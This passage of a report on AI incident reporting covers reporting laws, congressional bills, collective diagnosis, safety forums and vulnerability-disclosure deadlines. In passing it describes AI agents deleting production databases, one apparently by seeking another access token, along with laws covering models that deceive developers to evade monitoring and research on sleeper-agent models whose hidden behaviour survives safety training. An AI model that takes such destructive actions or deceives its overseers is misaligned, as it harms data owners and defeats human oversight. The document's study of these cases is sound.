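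Even a small antitrust risk can slow reporting if lawyers have to approve each message. Companies had official guidance on working with competitors until the previous administration withdrew it in its last weeks without replacing it, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. The two federal antitrust agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. The institute, which favours free markets, wants the new guidance to include "safe harbours" for AI safety and security, which describe conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge. Several antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's question-and-answer series *The Prompt* want safe harbours restored more generally.

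A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and an article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could write a similar law for AI safety. But Roll Call (2026) reported in June that a long-term renewal of the 2015 law was held up, partly because of political objections to the agency involved.

### What the law requires

Europe, California and New York all impose reporting duties on some AI developers. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines for Europe and California, and The Paypers gives New York's in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

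| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
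| Recipient | National authorities | State Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish individual reports | Yearly summary, anonymised and aggregated, from 2027 | Yearly report |

The European duty covers incidents that have already caused death, serious disruption of infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

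California's law applies to four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk. The second and third are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model, but these count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York adopted California's definition. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

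None of the three database deletions would meet California's definition. The European duty would probably not cover them either, because a coding agent does not normally fall into the high-risk categories, which include systems for hiring and credit. The public learned about all three without a legal duty to report, mostly because the owners of the data complained or wrote about them.

A short deadline helps other developers only if they hear about the report. In the hypothetical 300-day example, cutting the reporting stage from 30 days to New York's three would save 27 days, or 9%. But California exempts the reports from its public-records law, and its annual summary can't be compiled until the year ends. An incident at a random point in the year would wait six months on average for that, about twelve times the 15-day reporting deadline. An aggregated summary is also likely to omit how the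 failure happened, which is what other developers need to know. These laws will probably inform officials quickly and other companies slowly, unless officials choose to issue warnings.

The speed of a first report also depends on how much it must explain. Under the European Commission's draft templates, as Sidhu and colleagues describe them, the first report covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and the root cause can wait for a final report. The OECD and CSET frameworks call for much more detail about causes from the start. The Commission's approach seems better for an urgent hazard, as long as somebody insists on the final report.

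### Two bills in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal duty. Reporting under H.R. 9333, the bill McGregor hoped would help fill the gap, would be voluntary. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from Rep. Deborah Ross's office, compares the bill to the National Vulnerability Database, a federal catalogue of software flaws run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under the bill, NIST would set up a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one.

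The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as a condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone intended or suffered harm. A company could therefore report a flaw without admitting to an injury, which partly answers McGregor's concern. A university or research institution could run the database, and would have no more power to punish than NASA has. However, the text includes no protection from lawsuits or promise of confidentiality. For actual incidents, NIST would only bring people together to consider a voluntary process. Its report to Congress would be due within three years of the bill becoming law.

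Representatives introduced H.R. 9333 on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none a week later. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. There is no sign of a floor vote on H.R. 9333 since then. The same committee approved a similar bill in September 2024, and Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) lists no later action on it.

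The FRONTIER Act would make reporting mandatory. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee on 23 July. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it covers the same four kinds of event as California's law, but stolen weights and loss of control would have to be reported even if no one was killed or injured. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the deadline as 72 hours. Reports would go to a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce through a confidential channel that the public could also use.

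An employee could use that channel too, but *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill doesn't protect whistleblowers, although an earlier federal proposal did. Pilots report to NASA partly because doing so protects their licences, while an AI engineer who reported under this bill could lose their job. The bill would also override the California and New York laws instead of adding to them, so its gaps would matter more.

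### Sharing among companies

Companies can also exchange reports without waiting for Congress. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of their models. Outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members have exchanged under the agreement, how quickly they exchanged them, or whether any company fixed a flaw because another member warned it.

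Older industries have information sharing and analysis centres, which collect reports of threats from their members and warn the others. American financial companies have had one since 1999. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among priorities for AI security, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The paper recommends building dedicated, trusted systems, which suggests that these leaders do not think the existing ones are enough.

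Membership bodies avoid some of the legal difficulty because members can agree in advance on what to share and who may see it. They can also share information faster than an annual report can. But their warnings go first to members, and many AI failures happen at companies that only use the models. A start-up such as PocketOS would probably not have joined the Frontier Model Forum, so it would have needed a member, or the host of its database, to pass the warning on.

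## Working out cause and remedy through public discussion

A report of a failure often doesn't identify the cause, so somebody has to propose explanations, test them and choose a remedy. Publishing the report lets many people work on this, but they can also settle on the wrong explanation.

### When a majority is right

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet analysed groups that answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls his result the first and simplest of a whole family. Suppose that each of *n* people (an odd number) is right with the same probability *p*, that *p* is more than one half, and that their errors are independent. A larger group is then more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. The chance is

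P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* people are right. With three people who are each right 60% of the time, this is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%.

People in an online discussion rarely form their judgments independently, because they read the same posts. Suppose that half the time everyone copies a single source, which is also right 60% of the time.

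| Group size | All judge independently | All copy one source half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 80% |

The 79% is the average of 98% and 60%. Adding members cannot raise the group's accuracy above 80%, because half the time the group is only as accurate as its source. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a similar but more realistic theorem, in which large crowds make mistakes but still do better than small groups.

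The theorem also works in reverse when people are wrong more often than right. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 people is right about 2% of the time. Discussion can prevent this by giving people better information, but they then share any errors in that information. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes this as a fundamental tension between competence and independence, both of which most jury theorems assume.

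However, one reader is sometimes enough to diagnose a problem for the whole group. Suppose that each reader of a report has a 2% chance of spotting the true cause and that anyone who spots it can prove it to the rest. The chance that at least one of 100 independent readers succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If the same people voted without hearing the proof, the true cause might get only two votes. Public discussion should therefore work best on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to prove.

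### Do different kinds of people help?

A hundred readers with the same training may all miss the same thing. In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that variety can matter more than ability. In their simulation, problem-solvers searched for high values on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step sizes, and moved whenever one of them led to a higher value. Team members took turns, each starting where the last had stopped, until nobody could improve the result. Teams of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged about 94.5, compared with about 92.6 for teams of the ten best individuals. The best individuals tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

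Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a random team from a large enough pool of problem solvers will almost certainly beat a team of the best individuals. Apart from some technical requirements, the conditions are that no solver always finds the best solution and that, wherever the search stops short of it, some solver can improve on the result.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that this theorem is trivial. In a large enough pool, the "best" team consists of copies of the single best solver, while the random team contains every kind of solver. The theorem assumes that some other solver can always help when the best one is stuck, then compares the best solver alone with a team that includes all of them. Thompson also attributed the simulation's result to the known benefits of randomness in search, and objected to treating either result as a finding about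 people.

Thompson is right about the theorem. The simulation is still a useful illustration, although its result depends on the problem. Patrick Grim and colleagues found in 2019 that teams of the best solvers could win when neighbouring points had similar values, so that skill in one place carried over to the next. Studies of human groups provide better evidence than either model. Yang and Sandberg cite laboratory and real-world studies in which groups with varied knowledge did better, and add that members also need shared goals.

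A variety of expertise should help explain failures like the PocketOS deletion. Someone who knew AI agents could explain why the agent looked for another access token, but seeing why one request destroyed the volume immediately required knowledge of Railway's interface.

### How discussion can go wrong

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered six factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between attempts, some saw nobody else's answers, some saw their group's average, and some saw every answer in their group. Those who saw other answers came to agree more closely and grew more confident. The group's average did not become reliably more accurate, though an outsider could easily have taken the agreement as evidence that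 it had.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found a more encouraging result in 2017. They divided 1,360 people into online groups of 40 and let them revise their estimates twice. In some groups, everyone saw the answers of four others. In others, one central person saw everyone's answers, and the rest saw only that person's. In a third set, nobody saw anyone else's answers. The average became more accurate in the groups where everyone saw four others' answers, because people whose first guess was good tended to change it less and so had more influence on the result. In the groups with a central person, the average moved towards that person's guess, whether or not this made it more accurate.

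Many online discussions centre on one source, such as a popular commentator or the first detailed account of an incident. If that source is wrong, hundreds of replies may add little.

Models of research communities suggest that fast communication can also lead scientists to settle on the wrong answer. In simulations that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2007, scientists chose between two methods, one slightly better than the other, and learned from their own results and their neighbours'. When everyone saw everyone's results, the community settled sooner but more often chose the worse method, because a run of bad luck could put everybody off the better one before anyone had tested it enough. Zollman later gave the example of research into stomach ulcers. After a 1954 study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation,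 which was correct, for about 30 years.

In another 2007 simulation, David Lazer and Allan Friedman had 100 agents work on a complicated problem. Each agent copied a neighbour who had a better solution, and otherwise tried a small change. Well-connected networks did better at first, but less connected ones did better in the long run because their agents kept using several approaches.

People do not always behave as these models predict. In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search a hidden landscape for oil, and the better-connected groups did better. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that Zollman's effect appears mainly when the two methods are hard to tell apart and there is little evidence. Most outages are probably not like that, so people dealing with one should share everything immediately. Separate investigations make more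 sense when the cause is obscure and there is time for them.

A compromise is to let small groups debate separately and then combine their answers. Joaquín Navajas and colleagues tried this with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Averaging the answers agreed by four groups of five was more accurate than averaging thousands of individual guesses. But the questions had known numerical answers, and questions about the cause of an AI failure usually don't.

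### What openness did in the pandemic

On 30 December 2019, early in the COVID-19 outbreak, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about a disease like SARS. Screenshots spread, and somebody posted them on PTT, a Taiwanese discussion board. A senior official at Taiwan's disease-control agency saw the post in the early hours of 31 December. The official had the authority to act, which helped Taiwan begin inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan that same day.

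The publication of the COVID-19 virus's genome shows how much public data can speed up the design of a fix. A team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai had the sequence by 5 January 2020. On 11 January Edward Holmes, a colleague in Sydney, posted it on Virological, an open site for virus researchers. Two days later the World Health Organization published a test designed in Berlin, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalized the sequence for their vaccine. The Berlin team had started before the genome was public, guessing from social media reports that the virus resembled SARS and working from older sequences in public databases.

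Moderna's vaccine received emergency authorisation in the United States on 18 December, 11 months later and long after the test had reached laboratories. Trials and manufacturing took up most of that time, and no discussion site could have shortened them much.

A public database does not help if submissions go unpublished. Another Chinese researcher had submitted a nearly identical sequence to GenBank, the American public archive, on 28 December. GenBank's staff asked for missing technical details, got no answer, and did not publish the sequence. This quality control, normally sensible, may have caused a two-week delay.

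Researchers also posted preprints (papers that journals have not yet reviewed), and readers could criticise them at once. One, posted on 31 January 2020, suggested that the virus contained fragments of HIV. Critics pointed out that the matching fragments were short enough to occur in many organisms, and the researchers withdrew the paper within about two days. Science Chronicle (2025) cites a study in which the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints and 139 for journal papers.

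Some of that gap may exist because obvious mistakes are quick to find and journals need time to investigate. The medians also leave out bad papers that nobody caught. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022) reported 279 retracted or withdrawn COVID-19 papers as of December 2022, out of hundreds of thousands on the disease. More probably deserved retraction.

How quickly errors in published research were found depended on whether anyone checked the data. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study, supposedly based on 96,000 patients, that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates, and the World Health Organization paused a trial of the drug. Outside researchers found that the figures made no sense, and the journal retracted the paper 13 days after publishing it. An Egyptian preprint that reported huge benefits from ivermectin stayed up for eight months, until a student in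 London noticed copied text and impossible data. By then other researchers had included it in evidence reviews.

Discussion sites outside medicine had a mixed record. Writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum told readers to take the virus seriously in January and February 2020, before most Western governments did. But one popular LessWrong thread of practical advice recommended copper tape for frequently touched surfaces, and the virus turned out to spread much less through surfaces than through air.

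### 722 manuscripts and too few readers

Mathematics should suit public checking better than almost any other subject, because one reader with a correct objection is enough to expose a flaw in a proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI gave mathematicians a very large body of work to check when it posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with results in 372 groups. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems.

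OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on its construction. The file name of a withdrawn manuscript includes the date 18 September. If that is when the model wrote it, the mistake lasted 18 days inside the company and about one day in public.

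Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) adds that OpenAI had revised more than a dozen other manuscripts by 8 October. The company had prepared for revisions. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a public repository with a procedure for making them, and promises to act on feedback.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that counts only the errors people found. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, reported four days after the release that nobody, even at OpenAI, had read the whole collection. The titles and abstracts alone ran to about 40 pages. Specialists who read the papers in their own fields found some proofs that were wrong and others they could not follow.

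Computers can do part of the checking. About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step of a proof. None of the three withdrawn papers did. A proof that passes the check is correct, but a person still has to confirm that the code states the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because it allows all three numbers to be zero. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

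OpenAI never promised that the code covered every main result, and Xena expects the remaining tests to succeed. Five weeks after the release, though, many papers still had tests that nobody had run. Anyone was allowed to run them, but doing so takes expertise and sometimes a very large computer.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think releases on this scale defeat the purpose of publishing. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, and they now add that human attention for this is finite. They call the release "industrial pollution". That seems too harsh, given how much verified mathematics it contained and how quickly people found the worst known error. But they are right that posting something does not make anyone read it, and that applies to incident reports too. A report is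 more useful if readers can check part of it by machine, as they can with the replications that Wang and colleagues released.

AI may also make people share less. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned in September that even a rumour of someone's project can now set off a massive AI effort to finish it first. Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves.

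### Why AI safety is harder to check

Some questions in AI safety have answers that are nearly as easy to check as a proof. Wang and colleagues could show what caused a deletion by removing the suspected cause and running the agent again. Other questions, such as whether a model is being deceptive or how future systems will behave, are much harder. There may be no experiment that settles them in time, so researchers rely on judgement.

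In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how far such judgements agree. An AI model wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 safety questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field took part, and four of them scored each question's proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair.

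| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

The study's main finding is that agreement rose from 53% for all preferences before discussion to 68% for confident ones after it, where tossing a coin would give 50%. But discussion did not raise agreement overall. The rise among confident preferences, from 59% to 68%, is based on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, and could be chance. The discussions may mainly have helped people recognise which of their opinions deserved confidence.

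A vote can be useful even when agreement is low. If one proposal really is better and two people judge independently, each right with probability *p*, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 53% is consistent with people who are each right 62% of the time, and a majority of 11 such people would be right about 80% of the time. But the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether people are usually right or usually wrong, because agreement of 68% fits people who are right 80% of the time and people who are wrong 80% of the time equally well.

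Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons for disagreement in transcripts of the discussions. Misreading, confusing text, ambiguity about the task and ignorance of earlier work made up 37%. Conversation can clear these up in minutes. Another 44% came from different expectations, for instance about whether a technique would generalise, or from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. People need experiments to settle disagreements about expectations, and may never settle those about value.

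The study probably makes safety researchers look more divided than they are. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and some of the topics were outside their expertise. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. Agreement reached 77% on 92 pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher had a clear and confident preference. The best AI model matched those preferences 60% of the time, so models could not yet replace the experts for this task.

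### What safety forums have contributed

Much discussion of AI safety takes place on LessWrong and the closely linked Alignment Forum. The best example of a diagnosis there came in February 2023, when Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported on LessWrong that certain tokens, the chunks of text that language models read, made OpenAI's models behave oddly. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", for example, a model might reply with an unrelated word or an insult.

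With readers' help, they traced several of the strings to the usernames of people who played a counting game on Reddit. The likely explanation is that these names were common in the text OpenAI used to choose its tokens but rare in the text it used to train the models, so the models never learned what to do with them. Anyone with access to the models could test this. About nine days after the first post, ChatGPT handled the strings normally.

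OpenAI could fix its own product quickly, but the flaw remained elsewhere. More than a year later, in *Fishing for Magikarp*, Sander Land and Max Bartolo introduced an automatic way to detect such tokens and found them in many other companies' models.

Readers catch errors in research too. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, which LessWrong's *Research Taste* page dates to July 2026, had models propose ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much it matters) for safety papers. A commenter noticed that its first figure showed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper from December 2025, which was impossible because the model was released in October 2025.

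Influence on later research is harder to establish. A 2025 LessWrong post, *LLMs don’t have superhuman research taste*, introduced TastyBench, a test of models' research judgement. A commenter suggested giving the test to human researchers as well. Two papers, one by Baig and colleagues and the other *TasteVal* (2026), cite the post and compare models with human experts. The citations show that researchers read the post, but comparing models with humans is an obvious idea, so the comment may not have influenced either paper.

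The forums have also raised questions early. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published a paper, and a matching series of posts on the Alignment Forum, about models that might behave well in training and then pursue other goals later. In 2024 Hubinger and a team at Anthropic deliberately trained models with hidden bad behaviour and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove it. The finding was a valuable warning but not a remedy, and it came five years after the posts.

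Critics regard these forums as insular. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that forums, career advice, forecasting and prizes bind the field into a community whose activities reinforce one another. If members learn the field from the same posts, their agreement is weaker evidence than one would expect from their number, as in the right-hand column of the jury table.

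Yang and Sandberg describe the AI safety community as a "committed minority", a small group that other people's opinions hardly affect. They see this as an advantage and compare the community to the scientists who first warned about lead pollution and damage to the ozone layer. Such a group can keep an unpopular warning alive, but because it discounts outside criticism, it can do so even when the warning is mistaken.

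Voting adds to the problem, even without manipulation. Lev Muchnik and colleagues gave a single favourable vote to randomly chosen new comments on a news-sharing site, and those comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average than untouched ones. LessWrong also shows scores, and readers may take a high score to mean that many people have checked a claim when most of them only liked it.

These objections matter less for claims that outsiders can test. LessWrong's insularity made no difference when the subject was a token that broke ChatGPT or a date in a figure. A long and friendly comment thread is weaker evidence when the claim is a forecast about future AI. Critics from other fields would help, especially if they wrote down their own views before reading the thread.

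### Questions that no longer reach the public

Public discussion also needs people to keep posting questions. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, has become much quieter since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) compared it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. Experienced users cut back as well as beginners, and the quality of posts, judged by votes, did not clearly change, so the site lost more than easy or repetitive questions.

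The decline has continued. The site received about 200,000 questions a month at its peak in 2014, and fewer than 5,000 in December 2025. Chatbots did not cause all of the decline, since the monthly number had roughly halved before ChatGPT appeared, and many users complained of unfriendly moderators. Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found in 2024 that programming communities on Reddit had not shrunk in the same way, and suggested that their stronger social ties kept people there.

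The change probably saves time on familiar problems, because a chatbot answers in seconds, but it makes new problems harder to solve. When an update makes an agent delete files, the first person affected may ask a chatbot that has no information about the fault. The next hundred people may do the same, and none of them will find a page where the others describe it. In the pooling formula, this lowers *r*, the share of cases that reach a common record, and it also removes the place where a stranger might have answered.

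The company that runs the chatbot receives all hundred questions, so it could notice the common fault sooner than the members of any forum. But users of other companies' products will learn about the fault only if this company publishes what it finds.

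## Deciding what to publish, when and to whom

Anyone who finds a danger first, whether a chatbot company or a lone researcher, has to decide whom to tell. The choice is hard mainly when an attacker could use the finding.

### Four options

In the table, "vendor" means the company or project responsible for the software.

| Option | Who learns first | When everyone else learns |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The finder, and perhaps the vendor | Never, or when it leaks or somebody else finds it |
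| Restricted sharing | Selected companies or agencies | When the group decides |
| Coordinated disclosure | Those who can fix the flaw | After a fix or a deadline |
| Immediate publication | Everyone | At once |

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until an attacker finds it, and it gives users no reason to update. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid people who found flaws in their AI agents but published no advisories and assigned no CVE numbers, the standard labels that security scanners use to look for known flaws. People running old versions may never learn that they are exposed.

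Restricted sharing gives some defenders a head start. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding software flaws. Within about a month, they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. But everyone outside the group has to wait, and someone has to decide who gets in. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, generally refuses to share its reports beyond the vendor because it had seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

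Private warnings can also lead the people who receive them to hide more. After reports from Glasswing, Britain's National Health Service closed public access to its open-source code, a decision Willison calls poorly considered. Closing the code shuts out volunteers who might have found further flaws.

### The 90-day deadline

Under coordinated disclosure, software vendors used to choose when researchers could publish a flaw. Researchers at Google's Project Zero had worked that way for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months, while some never came. The team therefore set a deadline of 90 days, after which it published the details with or without a patch. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, counting short extensions. A report from Google probably gets more attention than most, so other researchers may not get as many flaws fixed by the deadline.

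From 2021 the team also waited 30 days after a patch before publishing details, to give users time to install it. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch released on day 47 and details published on day 77. Vendors that had nearly finished a patch could get 14 extra days, and flaws already under attack had a deadline of seven days.

On 13 November 2026, the team stopped waiting after a patch before publishing details. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team will now publish a fixed number of days after reporting to the vendor, whatever the vendor has done. The period is currently 90 days and will fall to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

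| Patch ready | Details public, old rule | Details public, rule since November 2026 | Details public, rule from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 30, 17 days before the patch |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 30, 53 days before the patch |

For now the change gives users of quickly patched software more time and users of slowly patched software less. By 2028 many vendors will have to work much faster to release a patch before the details come out. As of 3 November, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 closed reports from 2026. Vendors had dealt with 19 of them within 30 days and 36 within 60. Six more flaws had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. According to Willison's dates, the patches for the PHP flaws of October 2026 came 58 days after the first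 report.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also shortens the company's disclosure deadline, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with those reported in January 2027. The company says that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it can't be expected to stay private for months. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software. Unlike Project Zero, it will still wait after a patch before publishing full technical details, but for 30 days instead of 45.

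Vendors raised three objections with Project Zero to a sudden cut in the disclosure deadline. They said it would expose users to flaws that nobody had fixed yet, lead vendors to fix flaws with a deadline before worse flaws without one, and perhaps cause vendors that could not meet the deadline to stop trying. Phasing in the cut helps with the first and third problems, but not much with the second. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to send them reports more slowly.

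A deadline also loses its force if the researcher doesn't keep to it. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) noted that more than 150 of Anthropic's findings had passed their deadline without the company publishing any new disclosures. In November Anthropic gave the maintainers responsible for overdue serious flaws another 30 days.

Researchers can also announce that a flaw exists without describing it. Project Zero began doing this in July 2025, naming the vendor, the product and the dates within about a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor. Willis (2025) explains that products often contain other companies' components. A phone maker may take a long time to pick up a patch that its chip supplier has already written, and if the flaw is announced early, the phone maker knows to ask for the patch.

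### Swire's model

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) asked how security experts could be right that "there is no security through obscurity" if soldiers were also right that "loose lips sink ships". He proposed judging any piece of information by how much publishing it would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
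|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Publish, as open-source projects do | Share with those who can act on it |
| Helps defenders little | Publishing makes little difference | Keep secret, as armies do |

How much attackers gain from publication depends on how well hiding was working. A pit covered with leaves will probably stop the first attacker. It works less well against later ones if they attack often, learn from each attempt and tell one another, and the defender cannot move the pit. Attackers can usually probe software thousands of times and share what they learn, so hiding tends to protect software less well than it protects a battle plan. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls this model "semi-mathematical", because it ranks each factor as high or low without giving numbers.

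Swire concluded that computer security and physical security do not differ in any necessary way. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, called this "simply wrong" because people know whether somebody stole their chair today but not whether somebody hacked them. This is a good objection because defenders who have not noticed an attack will not change their defences in response. It also strengthens the case for publishing, since technical details help defenders look for attacks that have already happened.

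Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion belongs in the top left of the table. Many software flaws used to belong there too, because few people could turn a description into a working attack. AI agents make attempts easier and supply some of the missing skill, so hiding a flaw now works less well, but a published description is also more useful to an attacker. More flaws now belong in the top right, where the choice of whom to tell first matters most.

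### What earlier studies measured

In a 2010 paper, Ashish Arora and colleagues studied how vendors responded to disclosure. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. This is fairly strong evidence that publication, or the threat of it, speeds up the fixing stage.

In a 2012 study, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 software flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. While the flaws were secret, the attacks went on for an average of 312 days, mostly against few targets. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose, in the worst case by a factor of about 100,000, and many more people were exposed because they had not installed the patch.

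Both studies date from when writing an exploit required a skilled person, so their figures are a poor guide to how quickly attacks follow now.

### How soon attacks follow in 2026

Security companies measure this differently. In the table, Mandiant's figures come from Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026), and Rapid7's come from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*.

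| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant: mean time to exploit | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2026 report) |
| Rapid7: median time from publication to the US government's list of exploited flaws | 8.5 days | 5 days (2026 report) |
| Rapid7: mean time for the same | 61 days | 28.5 days (2026 report) |
| VulnCheck: median time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
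| VulnCheck: share of exploited flaws attacked by the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) |

Mandiant's negative figure means attacks began, on average, a week before a patch was available. A few long-running secret attacks can pull a mean below zero, so this may not be true of a typical flaw. The measures also leave out flaws that nobody exploits, which are the great majority. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws newly known to be under attack was 1.4% of the number newly published.

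VulnCheck's other results are less alarming than the headlines. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. The fall in VulnCheck's median may therefore partly reflect which older flaws entered the list. Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, close to the overall rate. VulnCheck concluded that AI's effect on finding flaws had so far been "real but modest".

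Defenders, however, are not getting faster. Tenable, citing Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, reports that the median time organisations take to patch has risen from 32 days. VulnCheck's data stop at the end of June, before some of the most worrying evidence appeared.

### When a clue is enough

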